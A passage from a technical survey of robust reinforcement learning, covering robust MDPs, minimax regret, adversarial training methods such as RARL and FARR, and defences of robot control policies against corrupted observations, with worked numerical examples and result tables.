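The adversary's best choice is $d(a) = \alpha \log\big(A\,\pi(a)\big)$, which lowers the rewards of actions that the policy favours and raises the others. An entropy bonus therefore protects against small errors in the rewards of individual actions, for instance when two actions look almost equally good and the agent misjudges which is better.

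No reward can fall by more than $\alpha \log A$, which is only 0.14 for four actions and $\alpha = 0.1$. A fall that turns a return of 10 into −20 is far outside the set. The equality also leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so it offers no protection against a slippery floor or a service that goes down. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) proves that the maximum-entropy objective can also provide a lower bound on the worst-case return under some changes in dynamics, but this requires a transformed reward, and the set of changes depends on the policy. A designer therefore cannot choose a level of protection against changed dynamics just by adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary reward.

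### Less cautious alternatives

The main complaint about robust MDPs is that they are too conservative, and the guarantee of 0 in the two-action example supports it. Rectangular sets allow every estimate to be wrong in the most harmful direction at once, which is extremely unlikely if the estimates for a hundred states come from separate data.

One response is to use sets that link the errors but keep the planning problem solvable. In a factor model, all transition probabilities are fixed mixtures of a few underlying distributions, so a single factor might represent the weather across a city. Grand-Clément shows that planning with this model is tractable if the rewards do not depend on the next state, but that the result is then the same as if the adversary chose separately for every state and action within the range the factors allow. Linking the states therefore does not make the policy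 any less cautious. When rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with one factor.

Another approach limits how often the model may deviate from the nominal one. Researchers call the best-known version "lightning does not strike twice". The planner adds the number of past deviations to the state, which restores the recursion. Suppose a service pays 1 per step unless it has an outage, the nominal model has no outages, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the adversary can cause an outage at every step, the guarantee is 0. If it can cause at most $k$, it uses them at the start, when rewards count most, and the guarantee is

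$$\frac{0.9^k}{1-0.9} = 10 \times 0.9^k,$$

or 7.29 for three outages. This suits rare, brief and visible faults. Grand-Clément questions how the agent can count deviations when it sees only the states, since an unlucky outcome under the nominal model may look the same as a deviation. The count is easy if a tool returns an error that the nominal model rules out, but not if it returns a plausible wrong number. A permanent fault also breaks the limit, because a sensor that fails for good deviates at every step. More general sets of this type, called $k$-rectangular, allow past deviations to leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for the future.

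Designers can also replace the worst-case objective with a soft-robust one, which averages the return over the models in the set using weights they choose. In the earlier robot example, the fast gait returns 10, or −20 after a fall, and the slow gait always returns 7. If the chance of a fall may be anything from 0 to 15%, the fast gait's expected return could be as low as 5.5, so the worst-case objective selects the slow gait. With equal weight on every value in that range, the average chance of a fall is 7.5% and the fast gait averages 7.75, so the soft-robust objective selects the fast gait. But the weights act as a prior, and the designer turned to uncertainty sets because there was no good basis for choosing a prior.

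Minimax regret avoids the weights. It compares the policy with the best policy for each model and minimizes the largest shortfall:

$$\min_\pi \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \Big( \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi'}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[G] \Big).$$

If falls never happen, the slow gait earns 3 less than the fast one. If they happen 15% of the time, the fast gait earns 1.5 less than the slow one. Of the two, minimax regret therefore selects the fast gait.

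This objective also fixes the problem in the two-action example when the adversary chooses separately for each action but has to keep its choice. If both actions are bad, every policy earns 0 and has no regret, so that model no longer influences the decision. If exactly one is good, the learning agent earns 4.29 out of a possible 4.74, a regret of 0.45, while an agent that always chooses by coin toss has a regret of 2.37. Minimax regret therefore selects the learning agent, whereas the worst-case objective rated all policies equally. Minimax regret is harder to compute, however, because the best policy differs from model to model, and the comparison with it generally cannot be broken down state by state as the robust update requires.

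A worst-case objective is still the better choice when the loss itself matters more than how it compares with the loss under a better policy. For example, if a robot falls and breaks, the damage is the same whether or not a better policy would have prevented it.

### When the real environment is outside the set

All these guarantees depend on the set containing the real environment, or at least some model under which the policy does no better than it does in reality. If the designer of the walking robot assumes falls in at most 8% of runs and they happen in 20%, the worst-case calculation selects the wrong gait and gives a guaranteed average of 7.6, almost twice the actual average of 4.

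A small error in the set need not be disastrous. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not depend on the next state, and the real transition probabilities are always within a total variation of $\delta$ of some model in the set. The return can then fall below the guarantee by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At each step, at most $\delta$ of the probability goes to the wrong state, which can reduce the return by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up these losses over time gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum return is 100, and an error of 0.001 per step can reduce it by up to 9.9. If the error is just over 0.01, the bound on the loss exceeds the maximum return and guarantees nothing. For long tasks, the bound therefore gives little protection against models outside the set, much as a slightly wrong prior gives a Bayesian agent little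 protection.

Some irregularities are outside the set however large its radius. A robust MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state, so a stuck sensor can make a robust policy choose an action suited to a different state. The model also lacks new states and actions, such as those that appear when a health application starts to support a new device. In a standard robust MDP, the designer's set stays fixed even when experience contradicts it, unlike the credal sets in a later section, which an agent can revise as it learns.

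## Training against a learned adversary

A robust planner has to find the worst model in its uncertainty set for every policy it considers. On a walking robot, friction, motor strength and outside forces can all change from one moment to the next, so nobody can list the possible models, and the set is rarely rectangular. Researchers therefore train a second policy, the adversary, to search for the worst case. The adversary gains reward when the agent loses reward, and the two learn together. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys adversaries that falsify the agent's observations or alter the dynamics. False observations need other defences, so this section covers adversaries that push the robot, interfere with its actions or change its simulator.

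### Nature as an opponent

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that treats nature as the opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The designer looks for a controller whose total cost stays below a fixed multiple $\beta$ of the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbance $w$ may be:

$$\sum_t c_t \le \beta \sum_t w_t^2 \quad \text{for every sequence } w_1, w_2, \dots$$

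The guarantee does not assume a probability distribution over the disturbance $w$. Suppose a cart starts at its target and its position error follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$. The controller applies the correction $u_t = -Kx_t$, and the cost of each step is $x_t^2 + u_t^2$. Under a steady push of $w = 1$, the error settles at $x = 1/K$, where the correction cancels the push. The cost per step is then $1/K^2 + 1$, which is 5 for $K = 0.5$ and 2 for $K = 1$. No other disturbance produces a higher cost per unit of $w^2$ for either controller, so the stronger correction, $K = 1$, gives the better guarantee.

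Nobody can solve this game exactly for most nonlinear machines. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) credits Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya with introducing it to reinforcement learning in 2005. Morimoto and Doya's method learned an actor that controls the machine, a disturber that works against it and a critic that estimates how well the actor will do.

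### Two policies that learn in turn

Pinto and colleagues extended this method to neural networks and called it robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, higher friction resembles a force opposing motion. A policy that withstands every force an adversary can find might therefore also cope with friction or mass that the simulator got wrong.

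The agent's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ both start with random parameters. At each step both observe the state $s_t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the adversary a force $f_t$, and the simulator applies the two together. The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. Together they play

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\Big].$$

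The algorithm first freezes the adversary and improves the agent over several updates. It then freezes the agent, improves the adversary, and starts again. Each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because a frozen adversary is part of the environment. Both the agent and the adversary learned with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a policy.

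The designer chooses where the adversary may push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues used five simulated tasks and trained 50 policies with different random seeds for each. These are the scores of the best policies with no adversary present:

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
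| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The two methods' best policies performed similarly, and TRPO without an adversary was slightly ahead on two tasks. But averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL did better on every task except the pole, which was easy for both methods. Pinto and colleagues then set the mass of the pole or torso, and in separate tests the friction, to values not used in training. The RARL policies lost less reward in both sets of tests. When mass and friction changed together, RARL scored higher for most combinations on the hopper and the runner.

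The adversary learned some subtle attacks. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary lifted it slightly, which reduced friction even though the adversary could not change the friction coefficient.

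These experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from the adversary's skill, because the baseline was trained without pushes and the comparison did not include random forces of the same size. The transfer to new masses is also an empirical finding that the game does not guarantee, since the hopper's adversary pushed only on the foot but the test changed the mass of the torso. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating training to small unmanned aircraft, with PPO in place of TRPO.

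### What the adversary controls

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a suite of tests for robust methods, sort later variants by what they let the adversary change. RARL's forces require someone to decide which body parts are vulnerable. An adversary that interferes with the agent's own actions avoids this choice. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, describe two versions that Chen Tessler and colleagues proposed in 2019. In the noisy version, the robot carries out a mixture of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

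$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step.

The probabilistic version prepares an agent for a controller that occasionally fails outright, while the noisy version prepares it for motors that are slightly out of calibration. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and a robot has to take ten steps along a ledge. The probabilistic adversary sends it over the edge the first time it gets control, so the robot survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and should take another route. The noisy adversary shifts every step a little, which the robot can correct if the ledge is wide enough.

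An adversary of this type can do only what the robot's own motors could do. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that it therefore cannot imitate large changes in mass or friction.

A third type of adversary sets the simulator's parameters directly. In M2TD3, a 2022 method that Zouitine and colleagues include in their suite, the critic estimates the return $Q(s,a,p)$ for a state, an action and a set of parameters $p$. The adversary changes $p$ to lower this estimate, and the agent changes its action to raise it. The suite lets up to three parameters vary at once over wide ranges. For example, the torso mass of a humanoid that has to stand up can be anywhere from 0.1 to 16. Domain randomization can use the same ranges, but it maximizes the average return over them, while M2TD3 tries to maximize the return for the worst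 parameters in those ranges.

### Training that goes in circles or diverges

Alternating updates do not necessarily produce a robust policy. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. Let $x$, between −1 and 1, be how far the robot leans north (negative if it leans south), and let $y$ be 1 for wind from the north and −1 for wind from the south. If leaning into the wind helps and leaning away from it hurts, the return might be $xy$. The robust choice is to walk upright, which guarantees a return of 0.

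Alternating training never settles there. Against a north wind, the robot learns to lean north and earns 1. The adversary switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south and earns 1 again, and the adversary switches back. The robot ends each of its phases with a perfect score but a worst case of −1. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) repeats the standard result that a game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone. But in the wind game, the adversary's equilibrium policy is to choose the wind by coin toss before each run, which a policy network that outputs one wind for each state cannot represent. Neural networks learn in small steps instead of jumping between extremes, but Zouitine and colleagues warn that gradient methods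 can also stop at points that are not equilibria.

Training can also diverge. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found instability even in linear-quadratic problems, which have linear dynamics and squared costs and are the simplest standard case in control theory. The cart above is such a problem, and it shows one way this can happen. With $K = 0.2$, the controller still brings the cart back to its target if nothing disturbs it, but a steady push of 1 now produces a cost of 26 per step. Suppose the adversary's reward is this cost minus 6 times the squared disturbance. It gains 20 per step from a push of 1 and 80 from a push of 2. The gain rises without limit as the push grows, so the adversary has no best response and its updates grow forever. With $K = 0.5$, it would lose 1 per step from a push of 1, and its best response would be not to push at all. Whether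 training succeeds can therefore depend on the initial controller.

Practical systems cap the adversary's force, which prevents infinite disturbances but not erratic learning. The UACER method aims to steady the learning by giving each side several critics. It combines their estimates $Q_1, \dots, Q_K$ of an action's value as

$$Q = \operatorname{mean}(Q_k) + \beta_n \operatorname{sd}(Q_k),$$

where sd is the standard deviation and $\beta_n$ falls from 1 to almost 0 during training. Early on, the agent favours actions on which the critics disagree and so explores them. Later it relies on the average, which varies less than a single critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that the combined estimate approaches the true value, but they assume that each critic is correct on average. If all the critics share an error, averaging does not remove it, just as it did not remove the stuck sensor's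 offset.

The UACER paper tested its method with five seeds on four tasks. Every five rounds, it measured the agent's return across a range of changed masses and friction values and recorded the average percentage drop from one measurement to the next. After training, each agent was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it.

| Task | Drop, no adversary | Drop, RARL | Drop, UACER | Return against new adversary, RARL | Return against new adversary, UACER |
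|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 60.5% | 56.4% | 17.4% | 107 | 335 |
| Walker | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 258 | 342 |
| Hopper | 33.4% | 30.2% | 27.9% | 14 | 97 |
| Runner | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 268 | 313 |

The returns against a new adversary are the stronger evidence, since UACER led on all four tasks, though on the runner its lead was within the spread between seeds, and QARL, the earlier method it builds on, came closer with 293. The drops are harder to interpret because ordinary training without an adversary was slightly less stable than RARL on the pole and the hopper. Much of the instability on those two tasks therefore seems to come from the task or the underlying algorithm.

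### Overfitting to one opponent, and a comparison with domain randomization

Vinitsky and colleagues found that policies trained against a single adversary can be weak against all others. They trained several agents, each with its own adversary and random seed, and then swapped the adversaries. Each agent did well against the adversary it had trained against and very badly against the rest, even though every adversary had the same powers. The final training scores did not show this weakness.

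Their remedy is to train the agent against a population of adversaries. The program draws one at random for each run and updates each adversary only with data from its own runs. If the agent in the wind example learns to lean north, any adversary that blows from the south gains an advantage, so the agent keeps encountering both winds. After training with three adversaries, the agents remained robust against adversaries from other seeds.

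The same experiments compare adversaries with domain randomization directly. The adversaries added up to 0.25 to each of the agent's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. The randomized agents trained on varying torso mass and overall friction. For the test, the researchers set the friction of individual body parts, in various combinations, to the highest and lowest values in the randomization range. These are the mean returns over ten seeds:

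| Training | Hopper | Runner | Ant (four-legged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Domain randomization | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

Domain randomization won on two of the three tasks, though only narrowly on the hopper. It had an advantage because its training ranges supplied the extreme values used in the test. But the adversarial methods also benefited from those ranges, since Vinitsky and colleagues chose the methods' settings based on performance on the same masses and friction values.

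Domain randomization can fail when its range is poorly chosen. The runner was trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value, and its policy became good at very low friction but did much worse on average. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. A designer who knows roughly what will vary and picks a sensible range may therefore do as well with randomization as with adversaries, and avoid the instability of adversarial training. Adversaries are more attractive when nobody knows which range is sensible.

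On the hopper task, robustness increased with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to decline. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a population of eleven received only about a tenth of the experience. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that undertrained adversaries cause the agent to learn bad habits, but they did not test this. They also say they have no theoretical explanation for why populations help.

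### Adversaries that make the task impossible

An adversary with wide powers may win most easily by making success impossible, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that can look for a bowl in one of three cabinets. If the robot tries, it earns 2 when the bowl is in the left cabinet, 1 when it is in the middle one, which is harder to reach, and −1 when it is in the right one, which is locked. If it does not try, it earns 0. The adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try, even though nobody would put the bowl there in actual use.

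Their method, FARR, calls an environment $\theta$ feasible if some policy can earn at least a threshold $\lambda$ in it. Where $U(\pi,\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, the game uses

$$U^\lambda(\pi,\theta) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\theta) < \lambda, \\ U(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large, for example 500. Because the game is zero-sum, the adversary loses 500 if it chooses the locked cabinet. With $\lambda = 1$, its best remaining choice is the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to try.

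In a grid world surrounded by lava, the adversary hid a goal that the agent had to find within 20 steps. The agent lost 1 point for each step that did not reach the goal and 15 points for stepping into lava, which ended the run. The ordinary worst-case adversary always hid the goal in the lava, so the agent learned to jump in at once, which lost fewer points than 20 steps of failed searching. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour because most possible goals were in the lava. An agent trained to minimize regret encountered both reachable goals and goals in the lava, but performed suboptimally on the hardest reachable ones. FARR, with a threshold of −10, produced the best worst-case return over the reachable goals.

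Lanier and colleagues repeated the comparison on the runner, the hopper and the walker, with random horizontal forces drawn from a distribution the adversary chose. The ordinary worst-case objective failed consistently because the adversary could make the forces overwhelming. Domain randomization and regret did well at some thresholds but left the agent vulnerable at others.

FARR requires choosing only one number, $\lambda$, instead of limits for every force and object. However, the program has to train a separate policy in each candidate environment to find out whether the environment is feasible. If that policy fails to learn a task that is hard but possible, FARR classifies the task as infeasible and the agent gets no protection in that environment. FARR also proposes new environments by random search, which would probably work poorly with many parameters.

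### Adversaries that are too strong for useful learning

Even a feasible task can be too hard for an agent that has just started training, so some methods use a curriculum that starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it. Curriculum Adversarial Training does this on a schedule that the designer sets in advance. In Wu and colleagues' test against new adversaries, it did worse than plain RARL on all four tasks and scored 0 on the pole task. QARL instead makes the adversary's choices more purposeful as training goes on, and its results against RARL were mixed.

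Kobayashi (2024), in *LiRA*, adjusts the strength automatically. The name stands for "light-robust adversary", after an approach to optimization that accepts a limited loss of performance in exchange for robustness. The robot learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and the adversary chooses disturbances $d$ that make prediction difficult. A second model is told what the disturbance is. LiRA limits how much this information may help:

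$$\log p(s', r \mid s, a, d) - \log p(s', r \mid s, a) \le \rho.$$

The experiments set the limit $\rho$ to 1.5, which allows knowledge of the disturbance to make the actual outcome at most $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as likely. If the gap exceeds this limit, the algorithm pulls the adversary back towards mild noise; otherwise, the adversary may grow stronger. An untrained model predicts badly and tolerates little disturbance, so training follows a curriculum without a preset schedule, with the adversary growing stronger as the model improves.

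Kobayashi simulated a worm-like robot crawling while disturbances moved the joints in its tail. He tested three levels of disturbance and added up how far the returns fell short of the best return under the mildest level. With two disturbed joints, the shortfall was 689 for LiRA, 994 for an adversary at full strength and 1044 for training with mild noise alone. With four, the shortfalls were 360, 394 and 556. The results varied widely between training runs, so LiRA's small advantage over the full-strength adversary in the four-joint test is weak evidence that it works better.

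Kobayashi then trained a real four-legged robot without a simulator, using virtual forces that its controller treated as real pushes. After 40 minutes of mostly mild disturbance, the robot tried to stand still under a force about equal to its own weight and lost its balance. After 80 minutes it walked along with the force, and its return had risen from 682 to 703. It also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions. The rise in return is small, and Kobayashi did not run a full-strength adversary for comparison, considering it too dangerous. An excessive disturbance during debugging had already toppled the robot and damaged its frame.

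When training continued to 120 minutes, the disturbances became more aggressive and the robot fell more often. LiRA should then have weakened the adversary but reacted too slowly. Kobayashi suspects that by then the failures made up too small a share of the stored data to influence learning. An operator would therefore have to watch the training and stop it in time.

A strong adversary can also ruin performance when nothing is wrong. Nie and colleagues measured this for Tessler's two action-robust methods, taking the better score of the two in each test. On the runner, the ordinary algorithm TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) scored 9745 without disturbance, and the action-robust methods scored 1461. Their own method does without an adversary network. It trains a critic that assumes the worst small change $\delta$ to every future action:

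$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q(s', a'+\delta)\Big].$$

This is the robust Bellman update with the uncertainty placed in the actions. The agent then improves a weighted mixture of this critic's estimate and an ordinary one's, so it does not give up normal performance entirely. These are the results with at least ten seeds, where the attack is the strongest of those tested:

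| Task | Condition | TD3 | TD3 with random noise | Tessler's methods | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | No attack | 9745 | 11167 | 1461 | 12088 |
| Runner | Attack | 2941 | 2902 | 676 | 3228 |
| Ant | No attack | 5548 | 5330 | 705 | 6228 |
| Ant | Attack | 719 | 2130 | 56 | 2853 |
| Walker | No attack | 3953 | 3830 | 2616 | 4725 |
| Walker | Attack | 740 | 1064 | 1070 | 1172 |

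The new method is the best in every row, so robustness does not have to reduce normal performance. But it still lost 73% of its return on the runner under attack, and on the walker, training with plain random noise came within about 10% of the new method. Nie and colleagues prove that their updates converge to the best policy against the strongest permitted attack, but the proof covers only exact updates. In practice, the method uses neural networks and finds $\delta$ with a few steps of gradient descent, which may miss the true minimum.

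### What a policy has proved by surviving

The broadest recent test is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 17 robust methods, including RARL and domain randomization, under 273 disturbance settings. On average the robust methods beat standard algorithms, but both groups did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. This complicates Gu and colleagues' finding that a method has to match the disturbance, because designers apparently cannot tell from a method's description which disturbances it will match.

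A trained adversary also proves less than its role in the game suggests. If $J(\mu,\nu)$ is the agent's expected return and $\hat\nu$ is the adversary that training found, then

$$\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu) \le J(\mu,\hat\nu).$$

The agent's score against $\hat\nu$ is thus an upper bound on its worst-case score, but a guarantee requires a lower bound. Exact robust planning provides a lower bound that holds for every model in its set. Adversarial training would provide one only if the adversary were known to be the strongest possible, and the swapped adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment show that a trained adversary can be far from it.

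An adversary may miss a serious weakness like that of the robot hand's fast grip, which failed only in the 1% of simulated worlds with both very slippery fingertips and very slow motors. Even an adversary that sets both parameters can find those worlds only by chance, because the score is 20 everywhere else, which leaves no gradient to follow. The chance that 100 random tries would all miss them is 37%.

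Training new adversaries against the frozen policy, as Wu and colleagues did, is a better test than the training score, and repeating it helps. But if each training run has a one-in-seven chance of finding a fatal attack, 20 independent runs will all miss it with probability $(6/7)^{20}$, or about 5%. If the training method cannot find the attack at all, repetition will not reveal it. These runs also test only the variations that the adversary can produce, and Lanier and colleagues note that even a perfect solution of the game protects only against those. A policy that withstands every push to the robot's feet may therefore still fail when a motor overheats.

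## Protecting a policy against corrupted observations and hostile opponents

A robot's sensor can report false values even when the motors, joints and floor all behave as the designers modelled them. Neither robust planning nor training against pushes covers this fault, because both assume the policy sees the true state. An opponent can cause similar trouble without falsifying anything, by making legal moves that lead the policy into situations that training never included.

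### True states and false reports

The usual model of false observations, the state-adversarial MDP, comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing everything the policy might see when the true state is $s$. An adversary $\nu$ picks a false state from this set, the policy chooses its action by looking at the false state, and the environment responds according to the true one:

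$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu(s) \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)).$$

In most experiments $B(s)$ is a small box around the truth, in which each reading may be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$.

Corrupting the observations leaves the transition probabilities and rewards unchanged, but the agent can still lose return because it can no longer match its action to the state. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors, one of them locked. It can try one door per step, it earns 1 when it gets out, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that sees which door is open earns 1. If an adversary chooses which door to report as open, a deterministic rule that uses only the current report cannot guarantee that the robot ever leaves. If the robot believes the report, the adversary lies, and if the robot does the opposite, the adversary tells the truth.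 If the robot always tries the same door, it never leaves when the other one is open.

Randomness and memory both help here. A robot that tosses a coin at every step has an expected return of $0.5/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.5) \approx 0.91$. A robot that tosses a coin once and remembers to try the other door if the first fails has an expected return of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$. No policy can guarantee more, since the adversary can send the same report whichever door is open. The 2020 paper proves more generally that a random policy can beat every deterministic one, and that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state.

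Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give a larger example in a grid world with a target and several traps. They computed the best ordinary policy exactly, without a neural network, and then let an adversary report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent repeatedly ran into a trap. Once the adversary is fixed, its false reports are an observation rule, so the problem becomes a POMDP. A standard solver found a policy with eight memory states that nearly always reached the target under the same adversary.

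A policy can fail because its neural network turns a tiny change in input into a large change in action, or because the plan itself leaves no room for error. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second weakness with a valley that has a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wide one. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice, but smoothing the network's response to its inputs will not by itself make the agent take it.

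### Penalizing changes of action

The simplest defence trains the network to act alike on similar inputs. For each state the agent visits, the training program searches $B(s)$ for the false observation that would change the policy's action probabilities most. It then adds the size $D$ of that change to the usual training loss $L$, with a weight $\kappa$:

$$\min_\pi \; L(\pi) + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big].$$

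A bound on the loss of return justifies the penalty. The original constant in it was wrong, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return with clean observations, $J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)$ the return under the worst permitted ones, and $R$ the largest absolute reward. With total variation as the measure of change,

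$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \le \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big].$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction raises the factor only from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R$. The bigger problem is the factor's size. Two returns can differ by at most $200R$, so the bound is informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by less than 0.01 on average. In practice the penalty is a sensible heuristic rather than a guarantee.

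The penalty can also lower the return when there is no attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the simulated two-legged runner, it raised the return under the strongest attack from −660 to 3028 but cut the return without attack from 7117 to 3632. On the hopper, a very large penalty weight cut the return without attack to 1436 and still protected the policy less than the method Zhang and colleagues propose instead.

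### Training with a learned observation attacker

That method relies on the fact that choosing false observations for a frozen policy is an ordinary MDP. The attacker sees the true state, its action is the false state, and its reward is the negative of the agent's, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The learned attacker made the runner and the four-legged ant run backwards, whereas earlier attacks had made them stop.

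In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the attacker and the agent take turns learning, as in the game with pushes. But the agent now faces a POMDP, so Zhang and colleagues also gave it a recurrent network for memory. They trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. This table shows the return without attack before the slash and the lowest return under six kinds of attack after it.

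| Training | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
| Action-change penalty | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

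Memory alone did not help. A recurrent policy trained without an attacker scored −886 under attack on the runner, worse than ordinary PPO. On the ant, which has 111 readings to falsify, the learned attacker alone helped little, and most of the gain came from adding the penalty. The combination was the most robust on every task, but its return on the runner without an attack was 13% below ordinary PPO's. On the hopper, it still lost 46% of its return under attack.

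### Certified lower bounds on action values

Passing attack tests shows only that a policy withstood those particular attackers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) instead calculate a bound that holds for every permitted error. Their method changes how the agent uses a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, without changing training.

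When an observation $\hat s$ arrives, the program draws a box around it that must contain the true state. It passes the upper and lower limits of the box through the network, layer by layer. Units that output zero for negative inputs are awkward, because the box may contain inputs on both sides of zero, so the program encloses their output between two straight lines. The result is a number $Q_L(\hat s, a)$ that lies below the network's estimate for every state in the box, and the agent takes the action with the highest such number:

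$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q_L(\hat s, a), \qquad Q_L(\hat s, a) \le \min_{s \in B(\hat s)} Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the network assigns driving straight on a value of 10 at a pedestrian's observed position but only 2 at another position in the box, while it assigns swerving a value of at least 7 at every position in the box. An ordinary agent would drive straight on, but an agent using the certified rule would swerve.

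Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, but the linear bounds are quick to compute. Choosing among 11 headings took about 20 milliseconds. In simulated encounters with pedestrians, the rule reduced collisions under both noise and attack, and it barely reduced performance when the observations were clean. When balancing a pole on a cart, the ordinary agent's score fell from 199 to 141 under noise, and the certified rule raised it to 180.

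The designer can't simply widen the box to be safe. Above a half-width of about 0.1, the simulated vehicle drove away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the wider box included states far from the training data, where the network's estimates were wrong. The certificate applies to those estimates, not to the return the vehicle will earn. Even with a perfect network, an attack that continues at the next step can push the return below the certified number, because $Q$ is the value of an action followed by decisions based on clean observations.

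### Cheaper training, from 2025 and 2026

ATLA needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training, because the attacker has to learn too. Nakanishi and colleagues remove the attacker's share. Since one side's loss is the other's gain, the attacker's value for showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ follows directly from the agent's own estimates:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \hat s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

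The agent therefore needs only one set of value estimates, calculated assuming the attacks will continue. This also lets it learn off-policy (from stored experience that older versions of the policy collected).

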